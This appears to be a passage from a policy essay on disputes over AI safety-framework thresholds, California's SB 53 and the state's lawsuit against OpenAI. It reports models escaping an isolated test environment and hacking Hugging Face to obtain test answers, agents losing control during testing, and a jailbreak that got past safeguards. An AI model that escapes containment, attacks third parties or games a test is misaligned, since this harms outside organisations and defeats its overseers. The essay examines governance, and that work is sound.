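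Regulators could reduce both problems by keeping the method the same and changing the questions, as examination boards do. The protocol would specify how to write tasks, how hard they should be and how to mark them, while the tasks would stay secret and change every year. It would be hard to keep each year's test equivalent to the last. METR's estimate of the pace of progress changed when it revised its tasks, and a similar change in an official test could move models across a legal threshold even if their abilities had stayed the same. Testers would have to run the old and new tasks on the same models and adjust the cut-off. That would require another judgment, but they could make it before anyone knew which new models it would affect.

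## Disputes over AI thresholds and who settles them

A developer and its critics can accept the same test results and still disagree about what the developer's safety framework requires. OpenAI had two such public disputes in 2026. In both, the company interpreted its own framework, and no outside body has ruled on whether its interpretation was right.

### Safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February and treated it as High in cybersecurity. For models with that rating, the *Preparedness Framework* requires, among other things, safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses them on a large scale internally. These safeguards are meant to protect against a model deceiving its developers or working against them.

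OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but not in real time. In the model's system card, OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to count as an adequate safeguard for internal use. The company added a note saying it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous. The wording could be read as requiring these safeguards for every model rated High in cybersecurity, but OpenAI had meant them to apply only when that rating occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

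The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was confident it had complied because the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests and internal experts had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing the model.

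OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the safeguards, since a model that gives up after an hour is unlikely to carry out a secret plan to sabotage research. But readers had little reason to assume such a large exception because, unlike the exception for guide dogs, it did not rest on a familiar custom.

The exception also raised a new question, whether the model had long-range autonomy, for which OpenAI had no robust test or threshold. The system card contained evidence on both sides. American government testers saw the model keep making progress on hacking tasks after tens of hours. Irregular, a security company, found that when the model stopped before solving a task, it had often asked for hints or given up. The model also solved none of the challenges in one of Irregular's tests of multi-stage attacks.

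Faced with this doubt, OpenAI treated the model as High in hacking because it could not rule that level out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of that ability. The table shows what the framework would have required under each combination of reading and default.

| | A High rating is enough | A High rating and autonomy are both necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the model as autonomous unless tests rule it out | Safeguards required | Safeguards probably required |
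| Treat the model as not autonomous until tests show it | Safeguards required | Safeguards not required |

OpenAI complied only if it was right about both the reading and the default. It could argue that a precautionary default for every ability would be excessive, since a company without a good test would have to assume that even its weakest models had the ability. That objection is fair for weak models, but GPT-5.3-Codex was OpenAI's most capable model for programming.

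California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public ruling has followed.

### Whether the Hugging Face models were Critical

In July, two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Critics thought the incident showed Critical-level cybersecurity ability, which would have required OpenAI to halt development.

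Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, gave this as the plain reading, because the attack had continued over a weekend without human help and used several previously unknown flaws. But he accepted that the framework's phrase "of all severity levels" left room for dispute. The threshold might require a more serious kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. OpenAI did not answer questions about the rating from Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*

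Apart from the question of severity, it is unclear whether the models' actions fit either route to Critical. The first route requires exploits against "many" hardened systems, but the models broke out of OpenAI's environment and into only one other company. The second covers a model that carries out a novel attack when given only a general goal. A narrow reading might exclude these models because nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, which they did to get the answers to a test. However, a model that attacks a company unasked is at least as worrying as one that does so on request.

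On August 7, OpenAI confirmed that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High and that Astra, the model it later rated Critical, had not taken part in the break-in. In the announcement, OpenAI did not give a rating for the unreleased model that had taken part or say whether the break-in had changed its view of GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI nevertheless did some of what a Critical rating would have required. Immediately after the incident, it stopped research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI described the slowdown as a choice to take the time it needed and did not cite a requirement to halt, so its response does little to clarify what the threshold means for the next model.

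The incident also revived the February dispute. Johnston pointed out that models which operated alone for days clearly had long-range autonomy and so needed safeguards even on OpenAI's reading. Yet according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI could reply that the framework requires these safeguards before large-scale internal deployment and that the models were only taking a test, in which case the dispute would be about what counts as "deployment".

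By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal deployments in which models use tools and requiring a safety review before each new stage of a model's development or use. These measures would protect against much of the risk that worried the Midas Project. They make it less important whether OpenAI broke its framework in February, but they don't settle that question.

### How SB 53 gives a framework legal force

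Before SB 53, a company that broke its safety framework faced mainly bad publicity. The law now requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and make no materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following it. Only the attorney general can sue over violations, with penalties of up to $1 million each.

The developer still writes the framework, chooses its thresholds and is the first to interpret them. It can also change the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Johnston called this arrangement a low floor, because a company can adopt almost any plan as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

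Because OpenAI can amend its framework, it matters whether its note explained what the framework had always meant or added a new condition. If it explained the existing meaning, OpenAI complied with the old text. If it added a condition, OpenAI was amending the framework, and the law required it to publish the modified version and a justification. SB 53 has no procedure for settling this question before a lawsuit.

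The law also excuses a statement about compliance if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer with a plausible reading of its own framework would therefore have a defense against a charge of misleading the public. That defense does not apply to the separate duty to follow the framework.

It may be unclear which document SB 53 makes binding. In February Nolan described the commitments in the *Preparedness Framework* as legally binding in California, but in July she called the framework voluntary. If SB 53 applies only to OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company could break the *Preparedness Framework* without breaching the law's duty to follow a published framework, though it could still be liable for misleading statements.

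For a developer above the law's $500 million revenue line, the maximum fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, or about 17.5 hours of revenue. If a safeguard delayed a profitable model by a month, the developer would lose far more from the delay than from one fine.

SB 53's incident-reporting rule is more specific, but state officials concluded that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet its threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). When a developer loses control of a model, the law generally requires a report only if someone dies or is injured. Officials can apply that test consistently, but it covers too little, because a model can break into another company's computers without hurting anyone.

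OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. Such incidents would include conduct that "could" get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. That wording would cover the Hugging Face attack, but "could" makes the boundary less certain, because officials would have to judge how close a failed attempt came to succeeding.

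### Reading ambiguity against the developer

One way to settle disputes like the one in February would be to borrow a rule from contract law. Courts sometimes read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, especially in insurance, where the insurer can choose clearer words before it sells a policy and the customer usually has to accept the text as it is.

The argument is at least as strong for safety frameworks, because the public has no part in drafting them and the developer benefits from any vague word that lets it release a model sooner. Courts often interpret penalties narrowly because people need fair notice of what the law forbids, but that reason hardly applies to a developer that wrote the framework itself.

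Under this approach, OpenAI would probably have lost the February dispute because it called its own wording ambiguous. A court would have chosen the stricter reading, under which a High rating alone requires the safeguards. Developers would soon learn to insist that their wording clearly favored them, and a court would still have to decide whether it did.

The more serious objection is that the approach would reward frameworks that promise little. Suppose one developer promises to "add misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use of any High model", and another promises to "apply the safeguards we consider appropriate". If courts read every doubt against the drafter, the first developer risks a penalty whenever someone finds a second meaning in its promise, while the second risks little because it has hardly promised anything. The first developer then has a reason to copy the second.

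Developers do weaken commitments that become burdensome, as Anthropic did when it made its promise to pause conditional on its competitors. SB 53 would not prevent this, because it requires developers to describe in a framework how they set thresholds and reduce risks but doesn't set a minimum level of protection.

A supporter could answer that the law should require every framework to name the ability that triggers each safeguard. Then a developer could not avoid the strict reading by promising nothing. But legislators would have to decide what a trigger should look like, and they may not know enough to do that well.

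A narrower version of the approach would do less to discourage specific promises. A developer could rely on its own reading if it published that reading before acting, but would otherwise have to accept the stricter one. OpenAI could then have protected itself by publishing its note weeks before the release. A developer might still publish a convenient clarification before every new model, but critics would have time to object, and the clarifications would accumulate into a public record of what the framework means.

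### California's lawsuit

The first major case to reach court did not depend on a threshold. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested dangerous models without enough oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

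The complaint's caption cites two laws, neither of them SB 53. One is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other concerns public nuisances, activities that harm a community or a considerable number of people, such as a factory polluting a neighborhood's air. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* also describes two claims, one under each law.

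The framework could still matter to the case. California alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies while assuring the public that its testing was safe. A judge might have to interpret those policies to decide whether the assurances were misleading. The Unfair Competition Law also lets the state treat a breach of another law as an "unlawful" practice, so SB 53 could enter the case. But the state could also win without a ruling on what "Critical" means, if the court found that OpenAI misled people about its monitoring or that its testing endangered the public.

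The two laws are standards in Kaplow's sense, so they can cover conduct nobody foresaw. SB 53 has no reporting rule that covers models breaking into another company during a test, but a public nuisance claim doesn't require one. The claim also doesn't depend on what the developer promised, so a developer can't defend itself by showing that its framework promised nothing.

The disadvantage is that other developers learn little about what the standards require of them until a court explains it. California argues that the possible harm from OpenAI's testing outweighs its social value. Two judges could weigh that harm and value very differently, because the tests that endangered outsiders also help developers discover what their models can do.

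Even the penalty is uncertain. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 losses of control as a violation, or $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million misled customers.

A ruling might also resolve less than the publicity suggests. A California trial court's decision does not bind other judges. Only a published appellate decision would create a precedent, and the parties may settle first. California also wants an order requiring OpenAI to change its practices. A judge who granted one might have to specify which tests to monitor and how to isolate them. These rules would be precise, but they would bind only OpenAI, and the judge would have based them mostly on evidence from two parties.

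OpenAI responds that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and its stronger safeguards. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-outs within days of OpenAI's, which gives some support to the claim that the problem is general. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, notes that outside evaluators have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. This might show that OpenAI's precautions were normal for the industry, but they could still have been inadequate.

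The case is still at an early stage, and no court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

### Who could build up a body of rulings

Consistent interpretation would require someone to decide many borderline cases and explain the decisions. The table compares the bodies that could do this.

| Body | Independence | Access | Power to bind a developer | Published reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and board committee | None from OpenAI as a whole | Full | Through OpenAI's leadership | At OpenAI's discretion |
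| California courts | From both sides | Evidence that the parties obtain | Yes | Yes, on appeal |
| EU AI Office | From developers, but part of the EU's executive | Documents and the model itself | Yes, through the European Commission | Reasons go to the developer, not necessarily the public |
| New York's new AI office and attorney general | From developers, but part of state government | Frameworks and incident reports | The attorney general can sue | Annual reports |
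| Illinois auditors | Required by law | Enough to audit the developer | No | Less than a court, since an audit is not a ruling |
| Evaluators such as METR | Separate organizations, but usually present by invitation | What the developer allows | No | Often, with redactions |

The EU AI Office, a department of the European Commission, has the strongest combination of access and power. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for one violation of California's SB 53.

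The AI Office could therefore insist that OpenAI answer the question it left open in July, if the Office considered the model's rating relevant to the company's duties under the Act. Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. EU law requires the Commission to explain a binding decision to the company concerned, but not necessarily to publish the full explanation. If the public version left out the reasons, other developers would learn that a model had crossed a threshold but not why.

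When New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January, a new office within the state's financial regulator will assess large developers and report every year. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The annual reports would be a good place to publish disputed readings of the act and the office's views on them, as the British financial regulator did with its case studies. Such guidance would settle less than a court ruling, because a developer could still reject the office's view and wait for a court to decide.

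Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, which begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor who checks compliance every year would have to interpret phrases like OpenAI's "in conjunction with", even if nobody had sued. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required similar audits, and the law he signed the next year does not require them.

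Financial auditors can reach similar conclusions about a company's accounts partly because they share detailed accounting standards. AI auditors will often have to assess a developer against a document the developer wrote. Two auditors could read the same clause differently, and neither would have to follow the other. Companies also usually choose and pay their auditors, which gives an auditor who wants to keep the work a reason to accept the company's reading.

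Outside evaluators have technical knowledge that courts lack, but developers can overrule them. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute spent about ten hours looking for a way around GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards. It found a message that got past them for 78% of a set of prohibited hacking requests, with up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI released the model anyway because it judged that its other protections made the remaining risk small enough. That judgment may have been right, but the institute had no power to test it against the framework's wording.

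Formal powers don't guarantee access either. California served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI replied mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. By contrast, OpenAI (2026) reported in July that it had invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to assess how its models behaved during the attack. A company may share more with evaluators it has chosen than with a state that might use the information to sue it.

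Regulators could combine these strengths by having evaluators establish what a model did, then publishing their own decision on whether it crossed the threshold. But while each developer writes its own thresholds, a decision about one developer would do little to settle disputes about the others. A ruling on what OpenAI means by "many hardened systems", for example, would not clarify what Anthropic means by "significantly help". If five developers each used ten disputed terms of their own, regulators would have fifty terms to interpret. Sharing ten terms would reduce that number to ten, and all five developers could learn what a term required of them from a ruling on any one company's model.
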